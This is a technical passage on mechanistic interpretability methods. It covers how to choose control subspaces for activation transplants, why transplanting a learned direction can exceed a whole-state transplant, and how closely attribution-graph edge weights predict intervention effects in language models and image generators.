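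A less demanding control is the subspace in which activations vary most. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses it when copying subspaces between versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning. Copying a selected eight-dimensional subspace from the original model into the trained one removed 75% of the accuracy gained in training. Copying the eight dimensions of greatest variance removed 22%, and copying eight random dimensions had almost no effect (−3%). In the opposite direction, the selected subspace transferred 50% of the gain, the high-variance one 25% and the random one 10%. A subspace chosen only for its variance therefore had half the effect of the selected one in this direction, which could not have been seen from the random control alone.

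Sharma and colleagues instead test the high-variance subspace as their hypothesis. They ran TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on pairs of real datasets and transplanted 64 of its 192 dimensions halfway through the network. In all but one pair, transplanting the 64 dimensions of greatest variance had 85 to 95% of the effect of transplanting the whole state. Random subspaces of the same size had 6 to 35% of that effect, and the 64 dimensions of least variance had at most 2%.

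This is good evidence that the information passes through a small part of the state, but neither control is matched to the tested subspace for its share of the difference. A random subspace of this size contains a third of the difference on average, and the high-variance subspace presumably contains far more. In a related test on TabPFN, a single direction accounted for 74% of the variance, whereas a random direction would average 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues also tried a donor dataset with target values shuffled among the rows, which left nothing real to learn. The same number of dimensions transferred 93% of the effect, which suggests that the subspace carries whatever the network takes from its examples, meaningful or not.

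Matching the share takes extra work, and some studies don't do it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares removing a chosen subspace with removing a random one in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't distinguish the importance of the chosen subspace from that of any subspace the model uses heavily.

### Random features and random edges

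An attribution graph often groups many features under one label, such as "Texas". The natural control for such a group is a random set with the same number of features in each layer. Birardi and Paulo (2026) used this control on Gemma 2 2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their method groups and names the features in a graph automatically. To check the groups, they suppress the features for one answer and amplify those for another, for example to change "Austin" to "Sacramento". They draw the random features from outside all the relevant groups.

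The following results use the same fixed settings for both kinds of set.

| Topic | New answer appears: named features | New answer appears: random features | Old answer disappears: named features | Old answer disappears: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Authors of books | 6.7% | 0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Company founders | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
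| Painters | 4.4% | 0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four topics, random features removed the old answer more often than the named ones did. If suppressing the "Texas" features made "Austin" disappear, that would therefore be little evidence for an edge between them, because suppressing and amplifying unrelated features might have done the same. Random features are much less likely to produce a specific new answer, or to move a particular downstream node in the direction and by the amount predicted from the edge.

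Both ends of an edge need controls. If the downstream node responds as strongly to transplanted control subspaces as to the upstream node, it may be sensitive to everything upstream. The upstream node may affect everything downstream if transplanting it changes control subspaces there as strongly as it changes the downstream node. As before, a random downstream subspace with $m$ dimensions contains, on average, a share $m/d$ of the layer's response. Both comparisons should use the layer's update, because the skip connection carries any transplanted subspace forward, even a random one.

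The equivalent control for a whole graph is a set of random edges between the same pairs of layers. More than half of the random edges that Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested had some effect, so showing that the graph's edges have some effect isn't enough.

A random baseline can also be uninformative because of how the score is calculated. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) took 64 sparse autoencoder features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium. They fitted a linear model that predicts each feature from the others and used its weights as the graph's edges. To score the graph, they divided the effect of removing a feature with many outgoing edges by the effect of removing a random feature. This ratio averaged 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both features were random.

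However, they calculated these effects inside the fitted linear model and never ran GPT-2 with a feature removed, so the score compares one part of the graph with another. All the features also come from a single layer, so GPT-2 performs no computation between them that an edge could describe. Many of the random features have no outgoing edges, so removing them has no effect, and the ratio can then reach its cap of 10. If half the ratios reached that cap, the average would be at least 5 regardless of the other half. Meherab and colleagues suggest drawing random features only from those with outgoing edges, which would make the comparison fairer but still wouldn't test GPT-2.

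### How many draws, and what to report

Suppose an experimenter draws $N$ control subspaces. If the tested subspace were no different from them, each of the $N+1$ subspaces would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The chance that the tested one comes first is then

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With three random draws, a real subspace that is no better than random still has a 25% chance of ranking first, so ranking first is weak evidence on its own. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 draws, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses 32 random controls for each real subspace, which gives 3%. It also includes four transplants that should do nothing, such as replacing a state with itself, to check that the software doesn't alter the output. A researcher who tests 1,000 edges at the 1% level should still expect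 about ten to pass by chance.

The control subspace itself has to be sampled more than once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses one random subspace in three training runs, which shows how much the result varies between training runs but not how much it would vary with a different random subspace.

If the draws agree closely, a few are enough to estimate their mean. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeats its analysis with five random draws, and one average effect, 5.49, varies only between 5.23 and 5.70 across them. But the mean doesn't show how often a control's effect matches that of the tested subspace. In the three-coordinate layer, random directions raise $g_1$ by 4/3 on average, yet about 2.7% of them raise it by more than 4, which puts the true edge at about the 97th percentile of the control distribution. The mean is even less useful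 for norm-matched directions. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so in a linear layer their effects average to zero however large they are. The experimenter should therefore compare absolute effect sizes.

The usefulness of a percentile depends on the controls used to compute it. In 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 1,000 random directions typically carries only about 0.3% of the donor–base difference. A subspace that carries 10% could easily reach the top percentile just because it carries more of the difference. Drawing another thousand random directions wouldn't fix this, but comparing the subspace with a few dozen others matched on the share they carry would.

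### Giving the control the same search

Researchers usually find the subspace or features they test by searching, and the search gives what they find an advantage over a random control. Suppose 1,000 candidate subspaces have the same true effect, but measuring them on a few prompts adds noise. The best-looking candidate will appear to exceed the average by about three standard deviations of that noise, so it will look special next to a single random subspace even though its true effect is no larger than the other candidates'.

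One remedy is to test the winner again on new prompts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) recommend using separate data for discovery and validation, and fixing the procedure in advance. Afendulev and colleagues fitted both the selected directions and the matched subspace on one group of facts and tested them on another. On the real datasets, Sharma and colleagues instead ranked directions by variance alone, so they couldn't adjust the choice to suit the outcome.

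The other remedy is to run the same search on the control. For each pair of answers, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of named groups and many amplification strengths, and counted the best result. This raised the success rate for book authors from 6.7% to 77.8%. They ran a similar search over strengths on random sets, with three sets per pair instead of seven combinations, and the success rate never exceeded 7.6%.

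Their other control was the features with the most influence in the graph. In a first version on state capitals, the top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states. The last rate equals that of the named groups, but this version also used the group names, which let them pick the best combination in the same way. Without the names, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

Birardi and Paulo call the second version the fair one. It removes information that a control shouldn't have, but it also leaves the control with one combination to try instead of seven. In a further test, they took 22 features that a person had grouped by hand, shuffled the group names, and ran the full search over combinations and strengths. The swap worked for 38 of 49 states with the right names and for none with shuffled names. The number of attempts therefore can't explain the success of the hand-made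 groups.

Shuffling also works as a control for subspaces learned by gradient descent. Researchers can shuffle the expected answers among the training pairs, repeat the training, and test the resulting subspace on new pairs. Some also repeat the search in an untrained network to see how much the search finds when the network has learned nothing.

For a direction that is an average of differences $d_i$ between $n$ pairs of activations, *SteerCheck* (2026) randomly flips the sign of each difference before averaging:

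$$v_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability.}$$

The control uses the same data and the same calculation, with sign flips meant to cancel whatever the pairs have in common, but they rarely cancel it completely. If every pair has the same difference $m$, the control is a shorter copy of $m$ or $-m$, and scaling it to the original length gives back the tested direction or its opposite. Collecting more pairs doesn't solve this, because the leftover part of $m$ and the random variation between pairs shrink at the same rate. A control that overlaps with the tested direction can make a genuine effect look unspecific, so the experimenter should report the cosine between the two along with their effects.

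## When transplanting a part does more than transplanting the whole

Transplanting a subspace can have a far larger effect than transplanting any control subspace, even if that subspace plays no part in how the network normally works. A transplant mixes donor and base states, which may produce a state that no input would. Later layers can then respond in ways they never do in an ordinary run.

### Mixing what varies with what matters

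Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals $x$, and the signal passes through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ is *dormant*. It would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input.

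The direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ and leaves out $h_3$. If the base input is 1 and the donor input is 5, the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Transplanting along $v$ adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the donor run. Transplanting $h_1$ alone would change nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and neither would transplanting $h_2$ alone, because it is 0 in both runs. Transplanting along $v$ changes the output because the difference in $h_1$ raises $h_2$ to 2, a value that $h_2$ never has in an ordinary run.

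An edge from $v$ to the output would pass every test described so far. The derivative of the output along $v$ is $\sqrt2$, and the donor's coefficient along $v$ is higher by $4/\sqrt2$, so the predicted effect is 4, which matches the measured effect. In a network with thousands of dimensions, random directions would have almost no effect by comparison.

The MLP blocks of a transformer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block multiplies 3,072 neuron activations by a matrix to get 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues examined the block at layer 8 while the model completed sentences with one of two names. This block comes after the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name and before the heads that copy the correct one. Wang and colleagues had found that disabling the block does little harm.

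Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for whether the correct name comes first or second. The donor prompt had the names in the opposite order, so a successful transplant should make the model choose the repeated name. The table shows how much each transplant reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name, and how often the model then gave the repeated name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the repeated name on average.

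| Transplanted from the donor run | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the copying heads' queries use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
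| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Transplanting the learned direction in the MLP neurons nearly halves the model's preference for the correct name, but transplanting all the neurons slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is left out. Comparing the direction with a random control couldn't have revealed this, because the learned direction would have looked excellent in that comparison.

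The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test and has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the copying heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider it genuine. They recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream because everything earlier layers write at a token position has to pass through it.

Overfitting doesn't explain the result for the MLP neurons, since the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording. The choice of a single dimension doesn't explain it either, since a learned subspace with 100 dimensions reduced the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones for the transplant. Whether such a direction exists evidently depends more on where the block is than on what it has learned.

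### Illusion or hidden structure

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but they acknowledge that the same facts can be described another way. In the small network, a transplant along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4 and one along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4. One could therefore say that the network has two real routes that always cancel, and that the transplant changes only one.

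They find this implausible for the block at layer 8. They argue that almost every MLP block between two communicating components contains such a pair of directions, and that it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the computation. They concede that the distinction depends on the choice of units. Rotating the small network's hidden layer can make $v$ the coordinate that carries the signal, with the other two coordinates disconnected and dormant. A similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of different components, and they regard heads and MLP blocks as meaningful units because these have been found to do different kinds of work.

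In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that leaving out the disconnected part would also discredit good explanations. In the small network, the right answer is $h_3$, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same two inputs, they calculate that transplanting only this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

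Their calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas a transplant along a direction uses a vector of length one. They add that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but at length one the output is 5 and nothing is lost. The same is true of the illusory direction $v$, because its relevant part also points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction the output depends on. So $v$ passes the test too. The small network therefore shows that the test is useless when the next layer depends on a single direction, but not that the test rejects good explanations in GPT-2, where the block's output depends on up to 768 dimensions.

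Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds. The directions along which activations vary across inputs need not be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect through later weights. A genuine direction will usually have some disconnected part, so finding one isn't enough to dismiss the direction.

They also dispute the importance of the experimental results. Their own search gave about the same scores, with 70% of answers as expected for the residual stream at layer 8 and 4% for the MLP neurons. They take 4% to mean that the search found nothing, since the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. A logit difference can halve without changing a single answer, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several heads carry this signal together, so a single component that removes nearly half of the logit difference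 is important even if it can't switch the answer alone. When testing an edge, the size of the change matters more than whether the answer switches, which favours the logit difference as a measure.

The reply is stronger on another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts recalled by GPT-2 XL, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the donor's answer and would probably fail on other facts. The conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

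If someone did convincingly establish such a case, Wu and colleagues would treat it as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That view is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a network can be made to do. But a graph of how a model handled a prompt is meant to show what happened on that prompt, so it shouldn't include a route that becomes active only during the transplant.

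### Why a part can exceed the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every learned subspace against a baseline, the whole-state transplant. This transplant involves no training or choice of direction, so its effect is what the network itself passes on through that site.

Let $\Delta = h_d - h_b$ be the difference between the donor and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, transplanting the subspace spanned by the columns of $P$ changes the output by $w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta$. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ divide the space into perpendicular subspaces, their projections add up to the identity matrix, so

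$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w^{\top}P_iP_i^{\top}\Delta = w^{\top}\Delta.$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. The same is true of effects on the input to a downstream node.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the state changes by $\Delta = (1,0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1,1)$, so the whole-state transplant has an effect of 1. A transplant along a single direction $d$ of length one has the effect

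$$(w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta) = d^{\top}Md, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1.207 and −0.207, which are the largest and smallest effects any direction can have. The strongest direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, at 22.5 degrees to each.

| Direction transplanted | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
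| Perpendicular to that | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Both (whole state) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The input doesn't change the second coordinate, but each separate transplant moves it by 0.354. These shifts cancel when the whole state is transplanted. The input changes exactly the direction (1, 0), which has an effect of 1, so the direction with the stronger effect doesn't isolate the variable better.

If $w = (0,1)$ instead, transplanting the whole state has no effect, but transplanting only the part along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 0.5. This is Makelov and colleagues' case, where the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

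If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and is less than 90 degrees, the strongest direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

This is 1.207 at 45 degrees but 3.38 at 80 degrees. Large angles are common in practice. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last layer, using the average change in the state and the average gradient.

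### What the training objective adds

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output at the last token position, where a whole-state transplant reproduces the donor run's output exactly. Distributed alignment search with its usual cross-entropy objective found a direction with a larger effect than the whole-state transplant in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole-state transplant, depending on the model.

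They then changed only the objective, starting from the same initial directions but penalising the squared difference between the direction's effect and the whole-state effect. The median result was within 3.0% of the whole-state effect. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more probable, so minimising it favours directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole donor state.

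Testing on new examples doesn't necessarily remove the excess. On unseen sentence templates for the two-name task, transplanting directions trained with cross-entropy still moved the output further than transplanting the whole state in all 13 cases. Unlike the selection effect discussed earlier, this excess is not a product of noise.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared transplanting a learned direction with transplanting the whole state at 18,221 sites in six small models, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. The direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, the direction had an effect but the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when it was transplanted together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

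Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Transplanting a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the altered position even when transplanting the whole state does not. Holding all later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the total excess but left 90% of the total whole-state effect. An attribution graph holds attention weights fixed, so it wouldn't predict this part of a learned direction's effect.

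A direction doesn't have to be trained to have more effect than the whole state. Excluding the two-name task, the average difference between classes, which needs no training, had 0.88 times the total effect of the whole state, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect, as the two-dimensional example suggests. But the first-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the last layer. At 4,894 sites, at least one learned direction exceeded the theory's predicted maximum, mostly because of changes in attention.

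These results also affect comparisons between methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, distributed alignment search scores a median of two to three times as high as the whole-state transplant. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's tests in six models and found that this excess made up almost all of the lead. Counting switched answers can hide the excess, because no method can score higher once the whole-state transplant switches every answer.

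### Reporting the whole-state effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned subspace:

1. Transplant the whole state at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever effect of the site is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and not to the site.
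3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned transplant with attention held fixed. In total, each pair of prompts needs at most five runs with a transplant. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and its negative counterpart. An effect of 1 means the transplant moves the output as far as changing the whole sentence would.

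| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last position, last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | not applicable | 0.006 |

Whole-state transplants show that "sweet" at layer 8 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10, whereas the learned effects alone would suggest the opposite. Nearly all of the effect at "cherished" disappears when attention is held fixed. The last layer has no later attention to change, so the excess there must come from the geometry in the two-dimensional example.

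The check's results can differ from Makelov and colleagues' judgements. In their small network, the illusory direction $v$ and the whole state both raise the output by 4, so $v$ passes with a ratio of 1. The residual stream direction that they consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so part of its effect counts as excess. Of the three directions, only the one in the MLP neurons both fails the check and is illusory in their judgement. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one, and that it can't settle whether an excess is an illusion or latent structure.

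An edge may still be correct when transplanting a part has a larger effect than transplanting the whole. Suppose the donor state differs from the base state in two features, one of which raises a downstream node by 3 while the other lowers it by 2. Transplanting the whole state raises the node by 1. Transplanting only the first feature raises it by 3, so an edge weight that predicts 3 is correct. The network can reach the state created by this partial transplant on its own if other inputs change the first feature without the second, but not if the two features always change together.

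### States that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study how often interventions create unnatural states, which they call divergent. Such states are hard to avoid. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, both $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is about 1.41$r$ from the centre and outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes contains every such combination of its points.

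They also measured divergence in Llama models for three common methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a variant of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other.

Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that the researcher is making a claim about. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, transplanting $h_3$ from input 5 into input 1 gives the state (1, 0, 5). No input produces this state, since $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input, but the output doesn't depend on $h_1$, so the mismatch is harmless.

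They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They construct a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A when the units' total activation is positive. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B states changes the answer to A, as intended, but only because the third unit becomes active. The two units that identify class A in ordinary runs stay at zero. In an extended version, the same intervention gives the expected answer in some contexts but makes the network output a third class in others, so tests in only a few contexts could miss the errors.

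Whether a particular divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The transplant along $v$ gives the state (3, 2, 1), which has the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5). This divergence doesn't harm a claim about which states lead to an output of 5, but it defeats the claim that $v$ carries the signal in ordinary runs, because $h_2$ is always 0 in those runs. Much of the disagreement between Makelov et al. and Wu et al. is about which of these claims a transplant should support.

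Grant and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the search. For each transplant, they average natural states in which the variables have the values that the altered state should represent. If $\hat h$ is the altered state and $\bar h$ is this average, the penalty is

$$\frac12\lVert \hat h - \bar h\rVert^2 - \frac12\,\frac{\hat h^{\top}\bar h}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert\bar h\rVert}.$$

The penalty is smallest when the altered state matches the average in both position and direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving the penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the share of transplants that gave the expected answer. The researchers then replaced the usual objective with a version of the penalty restricted to the learned subspaces, in a small network trained on artificial data. The distance between altered and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007,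 and over 99% of answers were still as expected. The subspaces also worked better on a group of classes left out of the search.

The penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. A transplant into a subspace never moves the state further than the whole-state transplant does, so even a spurious one can make only a modest change. Another option is to confine the search to a few dimensions that include the change the input makes. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, at an angle of 80 degrees, an unrestricted search of 2,048 dimensions could find a direction with 3.38 times the whole-state effect. If the search were confined to eight dimensions, the input's change and seven chosen at random, they calculate that the strongest direction would exceed the whole-state effect by about 3%.

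## How closely edge weights predict measured effects

Researchers have compared attribution graphs with interventions in language models and image generators. The reported average rank correlations between predicted and measured effects range from about 0.55 to 0.72. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which effects are largest, but most of the tests ignore the sign and absolute size of the effects. When edges are based on the cosine similarity between feature directions, a high cosine usually comes with a strong effect, but most strong effects occur between features with lower cosines.

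### Why the test has to use the original model

An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. Besides the attention weights, it keeps the normalisation factors fixed, so the input to a feature $t$ is a sum:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the coefficient of upstream feature $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of that feature on $h_t$, and $b_t$ is the sum of all constant terms, including the transcoder's errors. The edge weight is $a_s w_{s\to t}$. If an experimenter switches off feature $s$ in the copy and holds the other features fixed, $h_t$ falls by exactly the edge weight. This would happen even if the original model never used feature $s$, so the result is not evidence about the original model. *DifFRACT* gives this as its reason for switching off features in the original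 image generator.

Some tests in the original model are also bound to succeed. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues change its contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at the altered values, keep the attention weights fixed, and let the later MLPs respond. If the range reaches the layer where the downstream feature reads its input, the change can travel only through the skip connections and the fixed attention heads. They used these same linear routes to calculate the edge weight, so the test must confirm a direct edge.

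The effects further downstream are more informative. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C. When an experimenter suppresses A, the fall in B comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. Whether C also falls depends on the real MLP that B was trained to imitate. If that MLP doesn't respond as B does, C may not change.

### Switching off every feature in a graph

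Ameisen and colleagues ran their main quantitative test on an 18-layer research model with 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and recorded the coefficients of the features downstream. They compared the changes with a measure of *influence* that combines all the paths between two features. To calculate it, they take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence matrix is

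$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term contains the direct edges, the second contains the paths with two edges, and so on. If a direct edge from one feature to another has a scaled weight of 0.3, and a path through a third feature has weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the influence is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

The average rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. In three example graphs, few pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or a large measured effect but no influence. Because the test included every feature in the graph, weakly connected pairs served as a comparison for strongly connected ones.

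The result still falls short of verifying the edge weights. Influence has no sign, so in the example it would also be 0.5 if the direct edge were inhibitory and partly cancelled the other path. It also has no units, so it can't be used to predict how much a coefficient will fall. The altered range covered three layers, beginning where the upstream feature reads its input, so the setup partly guarantees the agreement for nearby pairs. Because the attention weights were fixed, the test couldn't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

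For each feature they switched off, Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Influence on the output predicted this change best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's coefficient. Influence differs from the direct edge only by including longer paths, so its better predictions suggest that the edges along those paths carry real information about a feature's effect.

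### Agreement falls with distance

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. They altered the state at one token position by changing an upstream feature, adding a random direction, or adding the direction that a feature reads. They consider changing an upstream feature the most realistic of these, since the model may barely use a random direction. They kept attention weights fixed in both models.

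One layer later, the two changes had a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. To see how these figures fit together, let $p$ be the change in the replacement model and $m$ the change in the original. If they have the same length and a cosine of $c$, then

$$\frac{\lVert p-m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2} = 2(1-c),$$

which is 0.4 when $c$ is 0.8. The figures are averages, but they are what one would expect if the predicted change had about the right size and pointed 37 degrees away from the true one. The relative error is then $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63, compared with 1 for predicting no change at all. That is a modest improvement, and any agreement in the residual stream includes whatever part of the original change the skip connection carries forward in both models.

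Over more layers, the predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can become completely wrong. Larger transcoders predicted the size less accurately, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are responsible, since the original model rescales its state after a change and the replacement model doesn't. Transcoders trained separately for each layer had similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest versions it then grew slightly faster.

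Errors also build up when transcoders replace the MLPs throughout the model and the part of each MLP's output that they fail to reconstruct isn't added back. With 10 million features, such a model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded the easiest cases by including only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

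Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy over several layers seems at odds with the success of their case studies. One difference is that the case studies mostly check whether the right groups of features become more or less active. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" using one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 suppressed the final-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

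The case studies also use stronger interventions than removing a feature, which is the change the edge weight describes. Reversing a feature's coefficient changes it by twice as much as removing the feature, so the predicted effect is twice the edge weight. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value before the output changed meaningfully. A case study can therefore confirm that a pathway exists even when the graph greatly overstates the effect of removing it.

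### Pairs of features in image generators

*DifFRACT* repeats this kind of test on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns a text prompt into an image in four steps. The model keeps separate residual streams for the text and the image, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the input to one target feature in either stream. The 86 tested graphs come from the paper's own case studies.

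In each graph, the researchers switched off the 30 features with the greatest total influence, one at a time, and measured the effect on the other 29. Attention could change in response, so this is a stricter test than Ameisen and colleagues'. They again used influence over all paths to predict the effects. They later tested 80 graphs in each of two other image generators.

| Model and target stream | Graphs | Mean rank correlation |
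|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image | 51 | 0.676 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text | 35 | 0.545 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image | 80 | 0.619 |
| SD3.5-medium, image | 80 | 0.584 |

Individual graphs varied widely around these averages. In FLUX.1[schnell], the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 for image targets and from 0.32 to 0.73 for text targets. A researcher with a single graph therefore can't assume it is about as accurate as the average.

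Linear correlations in FLUX.1[schnell] were higher, at 0.769 for image targets and 0.744 for text targets, because a few pairs with very large effects dominated them. Among pairs with weak or moderate influence, effects could differ tenfold or more even when the predictions were nearly the same. The graphs are therefore better for identifying the few strongest effects than for ranking the rest.

The text graphs had the lower rank correlation even though their features accounted for more of the target's input: 84%, excluding constants, compared with 46% in the image graphs. Most of the remainder in the image graphs came from error nodes. A graph can evidently account for most of a feature's input and still rank the effects of interventions poorly. Tripling the number of features traced back raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.658 to 0.691, and doubled the size of the pruned graphs.

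The pairwise test had no control group of unrelated features, but one case study included a small one. In the graph for a layer 12 feature that responds to reflections, the dominant source is a similar feature in layer 11. The researchers reversed the layer 11 feature and amplified it thirtyfold, which removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. They applied the same factor to two other layer 11 features whose edge weights were about 1% as large, and none of the 85 images changed. This supports the ranking of the three sources, although the researchers judged only the final image, not the change in the layer 12 feature. The control interventions may also have been smaller, because multiplying a weakly active feature by the same factor changes the state less.

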